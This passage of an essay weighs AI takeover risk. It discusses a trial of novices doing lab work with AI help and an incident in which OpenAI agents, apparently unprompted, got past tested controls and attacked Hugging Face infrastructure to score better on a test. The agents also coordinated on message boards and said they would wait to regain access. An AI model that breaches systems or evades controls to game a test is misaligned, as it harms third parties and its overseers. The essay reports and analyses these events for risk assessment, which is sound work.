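An AI that has found helpers still needs them to do the work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to attempt a core sequence of physical laboratory tasks, some with help from AI and some without. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

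This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily turn anyone into a competent biologist, or at least couldn't in mid-2025, when the models in the trial were current. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because the percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had raised the chance of success to 10%, a group of 77 would still have produced four or fewer successes about 11% of the time.

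The difference between this result and the hacking results isn't surprising. A program that fails usually does so within seconds, and an agent can try again thousands of times. But it may take days to find out that an experiment has failed, and the person handling the equipment may not notice what went wrong.

The trial also leaves out the obvious alternative of an AI paying people who already have the skills. Whether an AI could do this without arousing suspicion depends partly on how persuasive it is and partly on how carefully laboratories check their customers. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore more reassuring about amateurs who want to misuse AI than about an AI that can pay professionals.

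### Alarm and reassurance

The Hugging Face attack can support two different conclusions. Someone who fears an AI takeover without a leap in capability can point out that agents well short of superintelligence have already done real harm. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. To get better marks in an exam, they overcame controls that OpenAI had tested.

OpenAI had also had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same activity, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and restarted its tests on 7 July, the day before the agents created their new board. Karnofsky doubted that early warnings would be enough to prevent a takeover. This is some evidence for his view, because people had the information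 but it didn't reach those who would have understood what it meant.

A sceptic can reply that people found and stopped the attack. Hugging Face did so before it knew whose agents were behind it. OpenAI locked away the main model responsible and paused some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on 26 August. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

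Sceptics of the one-try argument expect this kind of learning from failure. Ordinary safeguards would probably also have helped. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

The containment doesn't show that people could defeat agents that expected resistance and had prepared for it, though. Many of the agents, including those leading the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut the rest out, and METR doesn't know why. The agents also weren't trying to survive. When they lost access, some wrote that they would wait until it came back.

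OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major one but thought it might be the last. It would be the last if the agents in the next serious incident could hide or win. If AI improves gradually, more failures of intermediate size seem likely.

Further evidence could favour either side:

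| Question | Result that would make takeover without a leap more plausible | Result that would make it less plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Models complete attacks on well-defended ranges without anyone noticing | Defenders with similar AI usually catch them in the early steps |
| Coordination | Different companies' agents work together secretly against their owners | Supervisors can easily infiltrate or divide groups of agents |
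| Persuasion | Long contact with an AI leads people to take serious risks for it | The effects keep fading, and people report suspicious requests |
| Laboratory work | Novices with newer models succeed much more often | A larger trial with newer models again finds little difference |
| Motive | Agents keep and defend access after it stops being useful for their task | Agents give up access once they have no use for it |
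| Learning from incidents | Agents get further each time, despite stronger safeguards | Later incidents are smaller, and monitors catch them sooner |

The last question may matter most, because even very capable agents are less dangerous if people improve their defences faster than the agents improve. OpenAI's pause gave it time to improve its defences, at what it describes as a significant cost. But OpenAI also expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Once thousands of strangers are running a model on their own computers, no company can pause its training or lock it away.
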